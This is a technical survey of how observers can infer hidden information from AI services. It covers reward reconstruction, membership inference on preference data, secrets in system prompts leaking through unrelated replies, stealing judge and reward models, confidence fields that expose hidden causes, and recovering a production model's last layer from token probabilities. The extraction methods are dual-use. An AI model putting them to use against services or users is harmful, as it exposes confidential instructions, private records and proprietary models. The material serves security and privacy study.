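### Why several rewards fit the same behaviour

Even perfect knowledge of both distributions would not identify a unique reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) found that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data.

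With best-of-N, any scores that rank the answers in the same order fit what the observer sees. With KL-penalised training, adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves the trained model unchanged, so the observer cannot tell whether the reward model scored the ibuprofen answer higher than an answer to a question about hay fever. If the KL penalty weight β is unknown, the observer cannot determine the scale of the scores either, because doubling both the scores and β also leaves the trained model unchanged.

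Other ambiguities come from the observer's choice of questions. If every cautious answer in the sample is also long, a reward for caution and a reward for length explain the replies equally well. The two rewards would favor different answers on a prompt where the cautious answer is short. Answers that neither model writes provide no evidence.

The formula also assumes that training reached the optimum. The implicit reward defined in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) can be computed for any trained model and its starting point, but it may differ from the scores the developer used if training stopped early or did not work well.

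None of this hinders a competitor who wants to copy a best-of-N service, because the copy only needs to rank responses correctly. But an auditor who wants to know whether the developer rewarded caution or length must distinguish rewards that may look identical on the prompts tested so far.

### Detecting a single preference record

Suppose the base policy gives two answers to a prompt equally often, and the service uses best-of-4. The service returns the lower-scoring answer only if all four draws produce it, so it returns the higher-scoring one 1 − (1/2)⁴ = 93.75% of the time. If a single preference record decides which answer scores higher, removing that record from the training data would reduce that answer's frequency from 93.75% to 6.25%.

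Each reply is 15 times as likely under one preference order as under the other. An observer who starts with even odds needs two matching replies to be more than 99% sure which answer the reward model prefers. Larger N increases the ratio.

However, most records do not change how the reward model orders the two answers. If the model would have scored the preferred answer higher anyway, because it learned the same preference from thousands of other comparisons, the service returns that answer 93.75% of the time with or without the record. To infer membership from the order, the observer would also need to know what the order would have been without the record, for example by training a similar reward model on other data.

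Jain and colleagues describe an adversary who writes prompts whose likely answers resemble the two in the record, repeats them many times and watches for shifts in how often each answer comes back. They argue that even small changes in the scores cause measurable shifts. With only two possible answers, the frequencies shift only if the change reverses the order of their scores. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a single record can move any score by at most 0.1, so it can move the gap between two scores by at most 0.2. That could at most make the pharmacy's B and C tie, and it is far too small to reverse B and D. But real answers come in many wordings with slightly different scores, so a small change may move some wordings of one answer past some wordings of the other, and the frequencies may shift gradually.

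KL-penalised training would spread the effect of records more evenly than best-of-N does. If a record raised the reward gap between two equally common answers from zero to 0.2, with β = 1, the favoured answer's share would rise from 50% to 55%. An observer would need about 900 replies to detect that with a 1% error rate. Under best-of-N, unless the provider adds noise to the selection, most records have no visible effect, while an observer can detect a few almost at once.

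### Reconstructing a reward from samples

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) applied it to two small language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They first used a known reward to train the models to avoid toxic language, then tried to recover that reward by fitting a new one that scored non-toxic text above toxic text.

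The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84.2% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger. The researchers then trained fresh models with these rewards. For the smaller model, the probability of toxic output fell from 12.4% before preference training to 6.7% with the original reward and 6.2% with the recovered one. For the larger model, it fell from 23.7% to 22.2% with the original reward and 22.3% with the recovered one, so there was little effect to reproduce.

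This reconstruction used more than the model's outputs, because the new reward was a single layer on top of the base model's hidden representations, which an ordinary customer cannot see. The researchers also knew they were looking for toxicity and drew the training sentences, 750 toxic and 750 non-toxic, from a dataset with toxicity labels. A classifier trained on such pairs would learn something about toxicity whatever the model's training goal had been. However, accuracy for the smaller model fell to 50% when the original preference training had gone badly, which suggests that the result did depend on the model's behaviour.

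The experiment also illustrates the identification problem. The researchers saved a reward after each of 60 rounds of fitting and compared eight that performed well on the smaller model. Some mainly penalised toxic sentences, while others mainly rewarded harmless ones.

*IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) came closer to using outputs alone. Its method needs samples from the trained model and from the model before preference training, but no weights or probabilities. For each prompt, it mixes one answer from the trained model with four from the earlier model and trains a separate network to pick out the trained model's answer. To do this well, the network has to learn how much more likely preference training made each answer. This is the log-ratio from the training formula, again up to a constant for each prompt.

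The researchers tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that they had trained with five known reward models in turn. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and true scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, but its results table shows that only one of the five reward models reached that figure. The reconstruction ranked pairs of answers in the same order as the true reward model in 84% to 88% of cases. In an ablation, increasing the data from 5,000 to 50,000 pairs of answers raised the correlation from 0.79 to 0.89.

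Beigi and colleagues then trained new models on the reconstructed rewards. GPT-4 rated the new models' answers better than those of the original trained models in 46% to 49% of cases, where 50% would mean equal quality. Direct preference optimisation on the same outputs did slightly better without producing an explicit reward, so someone who only wants to copy the behaviour can skip the reconstruction.

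The hardest assumption to meet is access to the exact model from before preference training. Developers of open-weight models sometimes publish it, but customers of a closed service normally cannot sample from it. If the service used best-of-N, the same method would recover a multiple of the log percentile instead of the score.

### Traces of hidden instructions

Hidden instructions leave traces in the replies they are meant to shape. Three studies from 2026 found that hidden text can also affect replies to unrelated requests. Studies of both kinds of trace differ widely in what they assume the observer knows.

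In *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied whether a company can tell that a competitor has copied its hidden instructions. They collected 288,000 replies from four commercial models under three sets of instructions: the original, a paraphrased copy and an unrelated set for the same field. On average, the choice of instructions explained 24.4% of the variation in how similar the replies were. The share was 42.9% for mathematics problems and only 1.7% for a general-knowledge test where most questions have one standard answer.

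One detector compares a suspect's replies with two reference sets. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.876 when the suspect used the same model and 0.725 on average when it used a different one. The observer must already have replies produced under the original instructions, so the method can confirm a suspicion but not reveal unknown instructions. It is also fragile. On one task with short answers, adding one sentence asking for a formal tone reduced the score from 0.978 to 0.547.

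*Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026) tested whether an observer can infer a secret from unrelated replies. Models were told a secret word, asked not to reveal it, and then asked to write a short story. The word never appeared in any story, but a second model given a secret word and two stories could pick the story written with that secret up to 79% of the time, against 50% by chance. Claude Opus 4.6 could name the exact word within 20 guesses for 14 of its own 30 stories. One story written with the secret "violin" described an elegant stringed instrument.

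In Fairoze and colleagues' experiments with secret numbers, the observer also read only text, but had first trained a decoder on the same model's replies to queries with numbers they chose. The observer had to know which model it was and how many digits the secret had. In the setup that revealed the most, the decoder recovered 82% of four-digit numbers exactly from Claude Opus 4.6's replies. Replies from GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast revealed nothing measurable at that length.

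The same researchers tested whether routine replies reveal which facts about a user the model has in memory. Their decoder flagged 64% of the facts that were present and 32% of those that were absent. A judge that looked only for explicit mentions flagged 8% of the present facts and 2% of the absent ones. The test covered only 15 facts about a single fictional user, so it is weak evidence of how common such leakage is.

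In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) placed a four-digit PIN in the hidden instructions of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, and asked it for lists of ten random even numbers. They assumed the best-informed observer, who had the weights, the wording of the instructions and the format of the PIN, and could therefore calculate how likely each list was under any candidate PIN. After discarding every list that contained the PIN or a close variant, they recovered 24 of 50 PINs exactly, using about 20 lists per PIN. By Fano's inequality, that success rate means each list revealed at least 0.27 bits about the PIN on average.

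| Study | Hidden text | What the observer had besides the replies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Full instructions | Replies under the original and unrelated instructions | 0.876 on the same model (0.5 is chance) |
| Holtzman and West | One word | A candidate word and a second story | Up to 79% correct (50% is chance) |
| Fairoze and colleagues | Four-digit number | The model's identity, the number's length and a decoder trained on that model | Up to 82% recovered exactly |
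| Bhardwaj and colleagues | Four-digit PIN | Weights, wording of the instructions and PIN format | 48% recovered exactly |

The request matters as much as the observer's knowledge. Holtzman and West found no leakage in short jokes, partly because models kept repeating the same ones. Claude Opus 4.6 told the same joke about atoms for 11 of its 15 secret words. Bhardwaj and colleagues got only chance results when they asked for numbers from 1 to 10. Fairoze and colleagues found that requests for lists of numbers revealed far more about a secret number than open-ended writing did. A reply apparently reveals a secret only if it leaves the model some free choices related to that secret. An answer about ibuprofen would probably reveal little about the pharmacy's staff discount code.

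The studies found opposite effects from stronger secrecy instructions. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-8B, a single list identified the right one of five conditions 79% of the time with a plain instruction. This fell to 44% with a warning about a leakage audit, still well above the 20% expected by chance. In Fairoze and colleagues' tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the decoder did no better than chance with a terse instruction but recovered 64% of digits with a long, emphatic policy.

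One possible explanation is that a secret can make a model either favour or avoid it when choosing what to write. About 2% of the Qwen lists contained the exact PIN, compared with at most 0.2% expected from uniformly random lists, so this model seems to favour its secret. A stronger instruction may weaken that tendency. The models that leaked most in Fairoze and colleagues' experiments instead avoided the protected number, and a decoder can learn from its absence. When the context contained several numbers, the decoder could recover only the protected one.

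Holtzman and West observed both effects. Under a plain instruction, most models wrote stories that hinted at the word. When told to avoid anything associated with it, six of seven wrote stories so far from the word that the second model chose the wrong story more often than chance. An observer who knows this can reverse the choice. But naming the word became much harder, with 2 successes in 210 attempts instead of 45.

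## What visible candidates, rankings and reward scores add

An observer who sees only final answers can count how often a service returns a given answer, but not how often the base policy writes it. Seeing the rejected candidates as well lets the observer count both. A ranking or a set of scores also shows how the reward model rated each candidate, so the observer no longer has to infer this from frequencies.

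### Rejected candidates as samples of the base policy

The candidates in best-of-N are independent draws from the base policy, so an observer who sees all of them gets N samples of the policy's behaviour per request. With four candidates per request, 250 requests to the pharmacy assistant yield 1,000 samples. If the base policy writes a dangerous answer once in 20 draws, the observer can estimate that rate with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. The observer will see the first dangerous answer after five or six requests on average, compared with about 160,000 for someone who sees only the selected answers.

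To judge the base policy, the observer has to count the winner together with the losers. When the base policy writes the four pharmacy answers equally often, best-of-4 picks B in 68% of requests, so B makes up only 11% of the rejected candidates, while the dangerous D makes up 33%. An observer who studied only the rejected candidates would think the base policy much worse than it is. The sample is also biased if a filter removes some candidates or the provider merges duplicates before the observer sees them.

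Visible candidates also make it easier to work out how the reward model ranks an answer. When an answer at percentile F is among the N candidates, it is chosen with probability F^(N−1). With four candidates, an answer at the 90th percentile is chosen 73% of the times it appears. If the base policy produces this answer 1% of the time, it appears about 40 times in 1,000 requests, which is enough to estimate its percentile with a standard error of about 3 points. With 1,000 final answers and 1,000 separate samples from the base policy, the standard error was about 11 points.

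A full ranking adds little for an answer this good, because the win rate already shows its approximate percentile. It adds much more for poor answers. An answer at the 10th percentile wins once in 1,000 appearances, so it will almost certainly have no wins in 40. A full ranking shows how many of the other three candidates the answer beat each time, which is enough to estimate its percentile, again with a standard error of about 3 points.

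With a ranking, an observer can also predict how the service would behave with fewer candidates. If a best-of-4 service drew its candidates at random from a ranked list of eight answers, there would be 70 possible sets of four. The service would return the top answer for 35 of them (50%), the second for 20 (29%) and the third for 10 (14%). Schweisthal and colleagues use this kind of counting to evaluate best-of-N for several values of N from one pool of samples.

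A user who sees several answers may not be seeing candidates in this sense. Some APIs have let customers request several answers to one prompt, but if the provider runs best-of-N for each answer, the customer receives only the winning candidates. Some chat products have shown two answers side by side and asked the user to pick one. The provider learns which answer the user prefers, but the user learns which one the reward model scored higher only if the display marks the answer that the provider would have sent. The two answers may also come from different models that the provider is comparing.

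### Counting comparisons and bits

An observer who knows which of N candidates won knows that it beat each of the other N − 1. A full ranking shows which candidate did better in every pair, for a total of N(N−1)/2 comparisons. With eight candidates, knowing the winner gives 7 comparisons and knowing the full ranking gives 28.

These counts overstate what a ranking adds, because many of its comparisons follow from others. If B beats C and C beats A, then B must beat A. The number of possible outcomes is a better measure of the information gained. Any of eight candidates can win, so learning the winner provides at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Eight candidates have 40,320 possible orders, so a ranking provides at most 15.3 bits. If the service reports each score as a 16-bit number, eight scores provide at most 128 bits.

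| Candidates per request | Comparisons from the winner | Comparisons from the ranking | Bits from the winner | Bits from the ranking | Bits from 16-bit scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 32 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 4.6 | 64 |
| 8 | 7 | 28 | 3 | 15.3 | 128 |
| 16 | 15 | 120 | 4 | 44.3 | 256 |

With two candidates, knowing the winner is the same as knowing the ranking. Each doubling of the number of candidates adds only one bit to the most an observer can learn from the winner, while going from 8 to 16 candidates roughly triples the most they can learn from a ranking.

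All these figures are for an observer who already knows the candidates. The text of eight answers contains far more than 128 bits, but the base policy generates it before the reward model scores anything, so the text reveals something about the reward model only if the developer also used that model to train the policy.

An observer usually learns less than the limit, because they can often guess the outcome. Someone who is already 96% sure that B beats D gains at most 0.24 bits from seeing that comparison. Many of the 128 bits in a set of scores may also encode trailing digits that don't affect which answer wins.

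### A reward model with 1,000 weights

A simplified reward model shows what these limits mean in practice. Suppose it describes each answer by 1,000 features, such as its length or whether it refers the customer to a pharmacist, and adds them up with fixed weights:

r(y) = w₁f₁(y) + w₂f₂(y) + … + w₁₀₀₀f₁₀₀₀(y)

The observer can compute the features of any answer but does not know the weights. If there were only two features, two scores would be enough to find the weights. If a 100-word answer without a referral scores 0.3, and a 100-word answer with one scores 2.1, then the reward model gives 0.3 points per 100 words and 1.8 points for a referral.

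Each exact score gives one equation in the unknown weights. A thousand scored answers determine all 1,000 weights, as long as the answers' features are linearly independent, meaning that no answer's features are a weighted sum of the others'. With eight scored candidates per request, this takes 125 requests. If the service subtracts each prompt's average score before showing the scores, eight scores give only seven independent equations, and it takes 143 requests.

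Rankings and winners do not provide equations, but an observer can still calculate the minimum number of bits needed to identify the weights. If each of the 1,000 weights is one of 1,024 equally likely values in a known range, identifying one weight takes 10 bits and identifying all of them takes 10,000 bits.

| View | Most bits per request | Fewest requests for 10,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of eight | 3 | 3,334 |
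| Ranking of eight | 15.3 | 654 |
| Eight 16-bit scores | 128 | 79 |

The minimum for scores is below 125 because the observer knows in advance that each weight has only 1,024 possible values, and solving the equations does not use this fact. Solving them is still a practical method, although rounding to 16 bits would leave small errors in the weights.

In practice, an observer who sees only winners or rankings would need many more requests than the table shows. As their estimate improves, they can predict the outcome of most comparisons and learn almost nothing from those. If the feature differences between candidates point in every direction equally often, an estimate whose direction is off by one degree gives the wrong order for only one pair in 180. To improve the estimate further, the observer needs pairs that nearly tie, but the base policy, not the observer, writes the candidates.

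The last step of a real reward model is often linear, but its inputs come from a large neural network, so the model as a whole is not linear in features that an outsider knows. For the 1.4-billion-parameter reward model that Jain and colleagues tested, the same calculation at 10 bits per parameter gives a minimum of about 109 million requests, even with all eight scores visible. That minimum is for recovering the parameters themselves, and copying most of the model's choices takes far fewer requests.

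### The gap between scores and labels in 2016

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) measured the advantage of numerical outputs in commercial services that sorted inputs into categories. Besides the chosen category, or label, most of these services returned a confidence value for each possible category.

The simplest model in the study was logistic regression with two categories. It computes a weighted sum of the input's features, adds a constant and converts the result to a probability p. Anyone who sees p can reverse the conversion, because ln(p/(1−p)) equals the weighted sum plus the constant, so each reply gives one linear equation. A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, the weights and the constant, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough to find them. Recovering the models in the study took 41 queries on average.

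An observer who sees only the label learns which side of a boundary each input is on and has to search for inputs close to the boundary. For the same models, an earlier method by Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many.

| Type of model | With confidence values | With labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two categories | 41 queries, no errors on test inputs | 2,050 queries, or 827 for over 99% agreement |
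| Softmax regression, several categories | 260 queries, no errors on test inputs | 26,000 queries, over 99.9% agreement |
| Small neural network | 5,410 queries, over 99.9% agreement | 108,200 queries, 99.2% agreement |

Tramèr and colleagues also tested the method on Amazon's service, using a handwritten-digit recognition model they had trained in their own account. Copying it took 650 queries and cost seven cents, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. The number of queries depends on the number of unknown parameters, so a model that was expensive to train on a large dataset can be just as cheap to copy.

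In the example with 1,000 weights, an observer who learns only which candidate won needs at least about 27 times as many requests as one who sees exact scores. Tramèr and colleagues measured gaps of the same order of magnitude. But their observer could submit any input, including inputs close to the boundary, while a customer of a best-of-N service chooses the prompt but not the candidates.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

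An observer who sees the candidates and the winner has a prompt, a chosen answer and several rejected ones. Developers' own preference data have the same form, so the observer can train an imitation reward model with the standard method. For each pair, training minimises the following loss, where y⁺ is the chosen answer and y⁻ a rejected one:

loss = −ln [ 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)))) ]

The expression inside the logarithm is the Bradley-Terry probability of the observed choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952, and Springall extended it in 1973 to abilities that are a weighted sum of features, according to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024).

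An observer who sees only final answers has to invent a substitute for the rejected ones. In *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024) had their own model write two answers to a prompt, trained it on the service's reply, and then treated the answer whose probability had risen more as the preferred one. A service that shows its rejected candidates gives the observer real comparisons.

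With raw scores, an observer can learn the level of the scores and how they differ between prompts, which comparisons alone don't reveal. Comparisons don't reveal the level because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), even a difference can be estimated only if a chain of comparisons links the two items. A best-of-N service compares only answers to the same prompt, so no chain links answers to different prompts. A neural network trained on these comparisons would still score all the answers, but the observer couldn't check from the data whether the differences between prompts were right. These gaps matter if the provider sends a refusal whenever even the best candidate scores below some cut-off, because with raw scores the observer can see how close each request came to a refusal.

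The other is the scale. When people make the comparisons, their inconsistency shows how far apart two answers are. If they prefer B to C 55% of the time and B to D 96% of the time, the gap between B and C must be smaller. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons can reveal the sizes of reward differences, while noiseless ones reveal only the order. A reward model at serving time is noiseless, so it puts B above C every time, whether the gap is 0.2 or 2.

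This causes a problem when the observer fits the Bradley-Terry model. If B always beats C, the loss is 0.60 for a gap of 0.2, 0.13 for a gap of 2 and 0.00005 for a gap of 10. A larger gap fits better, so without a constraint the estimate grows without limit. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the standard condition for a solution that is unique up to an added constant. The comparison graph must be strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. In a perfectly consistent ranking the top answer never loses, so the condition fails. The service's comparisons are more consistent than the developer's original preference data, which makes them worse for estimating how far apart the scores are.

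Comparisons across many answers can still determine the ratios between weights, but not their overall scale. In the two-feature example, a referral was worth 1.8 points and every 100 words were worth 0.3, so an answer with a referral beats one without unless the other is more than 600 words longer. An observer who sees the order flip at a 600-word difference learns that a referral is worth six times as much as 100 words. Weights of 3.6 and 0.6 would produce the same order.

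Soft best-of-N reveals more because it draws the winner at random. Among requests where B and C are both candidates, the ratio of B's wins to C's approaches exp(λ × gap), where the gap is B's reward score minus C's. The observer can recover every gap multiplied by λ, but needs λ to get the scores themselves.

The same ambiguity arises in *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which uses individual users' choices between two outputs to estimate what each user wants. The paper assumes that each user weighs up between 16 and 29 known qualities of an output. Multiplying all the weights and the random noise in the user's judgments by the same factor leaves the choices unchanged, so the paper fixes the scale by requiring the weights to add up to one. Comparisons also provide no evidence about a quality in which the two outputs never differ. For example, if every candidate refers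 the customer to a pharmacist, the observer cannot learn how much weight a referral carries.

Even so, a rough estimate was often good enough to steer a model. Shen and colleagues built a personalised model for each simulated user from 100 of that user's choices. The users preferred it to a model that weighted all qualities equally in 91.7% of decided comparisons for summaries of radiology reports, 77.1% for image captions and 64.3% for short stories. A hundred choices between two outputs provide at most 100 bits, or about 3.4 bits for each of the 29 weights in the radiology task.

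### Copying real judges from their scores

*JudgeStealer* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an outsider can copy a system that evaluates answers. The scores from such a system are the product that the customer pays for, rather than an accidental extra. Four of the systems were general language models prompted to act as judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A fifth, UniRRM, was a dedicated reward model. The outsider could send answers and read the results, but had no access to weights or token probabilities.

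The researchers asked only for scores and derived everything else from them. Scores for n answers to one prompt yield a ranking and up to n(n−1)/2 comparisons, but a ranking cannot be converted back into scores. Deriving comparisons from scores works only if the judge is consistent. When the researchers tested this by asking the prompted judges for comparisons directly, the results matched the derived comparisons 88.7% of the time on average. A prompted judge therefore does not behave exactly like a function that gives each answer one fixed score, and some of what an observer infers from its scores will be wrong.

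A 1.7-billion-parameter copy of UniRRM chose the same best answer as the original in 83.6% of pairs and 79.7% of larger sets. Its scores differed from the original's by an average of 0.64 points on a scale from 1 to 5. A baseline that spread its queries at random over scores, comparisons and rankings matched the original's choice in 76.7% of pairs and 74.0% of larger sets, with an average score difference of 1.06 points.

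The main method also chose its inputs more carefully and trained the copy differently, so the scores explain only part of the difference. One test on GPT-5.4 helps separate these effects. The full method agreed with the judge on 78.3% of comparisons, the same method with randomly chosen inputs on 74.0%, and the baseline on 42.3%. But on another dataset, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the baseline did slightly better than the full method, at 78.9% against 76.2%. Asking for scores seems to be an efficient way to use a limited number of queries, but the size of the advantage varies widely.

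Sun and colleagues also varied the number of queries. In their test on GPT-5.4, the copy agreed with the judge on more than 70% of comparisons after they sent only 0.5% of their prompt pool for scoring. Larger copies did better, although the gains on comparisons shrank above 4 billion parameters. The copies reproduce many of the judge's choices on ordinary answers, although their parameters are nowhere near the original's.

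### When a fuller view adds almost nothing

Seeing more fields does not always help an observer learn a particular secret. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) presents AgentScore, a system that builds short checklists for doctors, for example to estimate a patient's risk of dying in hospital. A language model proposes rules, and separate software tests them on patient records and returns summary statistics. The finished checklist has at most six rules, while the transcript of the process records the statistics for the rules the system tried.

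The researchers tested whether the finished checklist or the transcript reveals if a particular patient was in the data. They simulated rule selection without a language model on pairs of datasets that differed by one patient, and trained an attacker to tell the datasets in each pair apart. Averaged over eight tasks, the attacker scored 0.507 with the checklist, 0.501 with the transcript and 0.509 with both, where guessing would score 0.5.

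A ranking of eight candidates can provide up to 15.3 bits about the reward model while revealing almost nothing about one preference record among many thousands. Similarly, one patient among thousands barely changes a summary statistic, so a longer list of summary statistics may reveal very little about that patient.

The average may hide a few exposed patients, though. When Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues let the attacker wrongly flag 1% of absent patients, it correctly flagged 5.5% of present patients when it used both views and 4.8% when it used only the checklist. Guessing would correctly flag 1%. They report no margins of error for these rates and say that the audit is not a formal privacy guarantee.

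## What token probabilities, confidence fields and reasoning traces add

Customers rarely see rejected candidates or reward scores, but many services return the answer with a confidence value, a probability for each option, the probability of each token, or the reasoning that led to the answer. Customers use these fields to decide, for example, which answers a person should check. The fields can also reveal hidden instructions and private records, because both are part of the model's input.

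### Confidence fields and the TUPLE-Bench audit

Suppose the pharmacy chain uses a model to sort orders for its couriers. Couriers are allowed to know that an order is waiting for a pharmacist's check, but not whether the reason is a drug interaction or a doubtful prescription. The model reads the private file and returns "pharmacist's check" in both cases. If it tends to give that category a probability of 97% for a drug interaction and 80% for a doubtful prescription, a courier who sees the probability can often work out the reason.

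*TUPLE-Bench*, from October 2026, measured how often this works. Its 720 pairs of invented cases come from parcel delivery, equipment repair and IT support. The two cases in each pair look identical from outside and belong to the same category, such as a delayed parcel, but have different hidden causes, such as a missed transfer and a sorting backlog. The model reads a private note about the cause and picks one of four categories, none of which names the cause.

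The researchers saved one reply per case from each of nine models and made five views of each reply, so differences between views cannot come from differences between replies. For each model and view, they trained decoders on replies with known causes and tested them on 288 new cases. They gave the decoders the correct category and the two possible causes, so guessing would succeed half the time.

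| What the observer sees | Hidden cause identified, range over nine models |
|---|---|
| No reply | 50% |
| Category | 51.04–57.64% |
| Category and confidence | 2.43–10.42 points more than with the category alone |
| Category and probabilities | 62.50–77.78% |
| Category, probabilities and confidence | 62.85–75.35% |

The category alone can reveal something about the cause if a model miscategorizes one cause more often than the other, because an observer who knows the correct category can learn from the error. The effect is small, and with 288 test cases the lower end of the range is indistinguishable from guessing. Adding the probabilities and the confidence value raised the success rate by 11.46 to 23.61 percentage points, depending on the model. By Fano's inequality, success rates of 62.85% and 75.35% mean that a full reply carried on average at least 0.05 and 0.19 bits about the cause,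 respectively.

For four of the nine models, the decoder did worse with all the fields than with the confidence value left out. An extra field cannot remove information, and the researchers suggest that limited training data and the way they selected decoders may explain the gap. The success rates therefore show what these decoders could extract, and a better decoder might extract more. The rates also vary by subject: for model d1, the decoder used the full output to identify 53.13% of causes in parcel delivery and 78.13% in equipment repair.

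Providers have a reason to return the probabilities anyway. *TUPLE-Bench* simulated three decisions that a customer might base on the reply:

- whether to act on the category or pay for a review
- whether to pay for one extra check before acting
- which action to take when some mistakes cost more than others

Using the full output instead of the category alone lowered the average cost for every model and every decision, by between 9.52% and 75.68%. The confidence value was less useful: for the model Sage, adding it to the category raised the cost of the second decision from 0.111 to 0.147, on a scale where a wrong action costs 10. A provider who wants to withhold one field could therefore start with the confidence value. For Sage, however, this would hide nothing if the probabilities remained, because its confidence value is the highest probability.

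The cases are synthetic and were checked by other AI models, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often real services leak. The observer also knows more than a real courier would. A courier would seldom know that only two causes are possible, and would need hundreds of past replies with known causes to train a decoder. In other ways the test limits the observer, who sees only one reply and cannot ask further questions.

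### Scores that remain after a refusal

In a separate test, the researchers did list the hidden causes as options, giving the model all sixteen in the subject area plus WITHHOLD. They instructed the model to choose WITHHOLD if the recipient was not allowed to know the cause, but its reply still contained a score for every option. If a model gives WITHHOLD 96%, "regulator drift" 3% and the other fifteen causes 1% between them, it has formally refused, but anyone who reads the scores can see which cause it rates most likely.

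The researchers removed WITHHOLD from the list and took the cause with the highest remaining score. They counted ties as failures. Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

| Model | Chose WITHHOLD | Cause identified when it withheld | Cause identified overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sage | 98.96% | 98.25% | 98.26% |
| Mercury Decide | 97.92% | 99.50% | 99.51% |
| JevK5 | 92.57% | 91.22% | 91.88% |
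| Clef | 78.96% | 99.03% | 99.24% |
| Decider | 76.53% | 99.91% | 99.93% |
| TypeSafe | 61.88% | 98.09% | 98.75% |
| d1 | 60.97% | 91.91% | 93.89% |
| Clef-flash | 32.29% | 87.53% | 93.68% |
| OpenJev | 0.00% | – | 96.94% |

The last column also counts replies in which the model named the correct cause. Sage followed the instruction almost every time and OpenJev never did, yet an observer who reads the scores learns the cause about equally often from both. An auditor who checked only the chosen option would rate Sage as nearly perfect.

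For this test, the observer needs only the labelled scores, not the trained decoder and shortlist of two causes that the first test required. The provider can avoid this problem by not offering secret causes as options, but the first test shows that some information would still leak.

### Token probabilities and the base policy

The scores in *TUPLE-Bench* rate a short list of options, while token probabilities cover every token of a reply. Multiplying these token probabilities gives the probability of the whole reply. If a reply has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 50%, the model would produce that exact reply about once in a million attempts. An observer who could only count replies would need millions of them to estimate that probability.

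Token probabilities can therefore supply the number missing from the analysis of best-of-N. The base policy writes each candidate before selection, so the selected reply's token probabilities normally show how likely the base policy was to write it, not how often the service returns it. Suppose the pharmacy assistant returns B in 68.4% of its replies, and B's token probabilities multiply to 25%. An observer who knows that N = 4 can conclude that B is the top-ranked answer, because a lower-ranked answer with that probability would appear less often.

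If the provider instead used the reward scores to train the model, the token probabilities come from the trained model, and the observer still needs the earlier model's probabilities.

Hidden reasoning makes both calculations unreliable. When a model reasons before it answers, the probabilities of its answer tokens depend on that reasoning. If half of its reasoning traces firmly settle on B and half on C, each reply will show a probability close to 100% for its answer, although the model gives each answer only half the time.

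### How outsiders recovered part of a model in 2024

Token probabilities also contain information about the model itself. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used them to recover the last layer of several commercial models.

A language model condenses the text it has processed so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The length of this list, the hidden dimension, is typically a few thousand. The last layer is a table of weights that converts the hidden state into one logit for each token in the vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 tokens, and the model then turns the logits into probabilities. The few thousand numbers in the hidden state therefore determine all 100,000 logits.

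A tiny model shows how an outsider can detect this. Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, a and b, and the vocabulary has five words with the logits a, b, a + b, a − b and 2a. Three prompts might produce these results:

| Prompt | Hidden state (not visible) | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 1, 2 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, −1, 0 |
| 3 | 3, 2 | 3, 2, 5, 1, 6 |

The third row of logits is three times the first plus twice the second. Every later row will also be a weighted sum of the first two, so an observer who sees only the logits can conclude that the hidden dimension is two. With a real model, the observer collects several thousand lists of logits and counts how many are independent. Rounding errors blur the count slightly, but Carlini and colleagues still found a clear cutoff at the right place. They tested six open models, and for five of them the estimate was within one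 of the true hidden dimension. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the method gave 757 instead of 768 because the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

An observer can also recover the last layer from the same lists, up to a change of coordinates. Rewriting every hidden state in different coordinates and adjusting the weights to match would leave the logits unchanged, so no number of queries can show which version the provider uses. Skalse and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in rewards.

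The researchers recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20, and found that their hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $200, and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000. They had OpenAI's permission to extract the layers and deleted the data afterwards.

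The last layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B, with a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it holds about 131 million of roughly 7 billion weights. An observer can learn little from the last layer about preference data or a separate reward model. But a competitor can use the hidden dimension to roughly estimate the model's total size, which OpenAI and Google had declined to publish.

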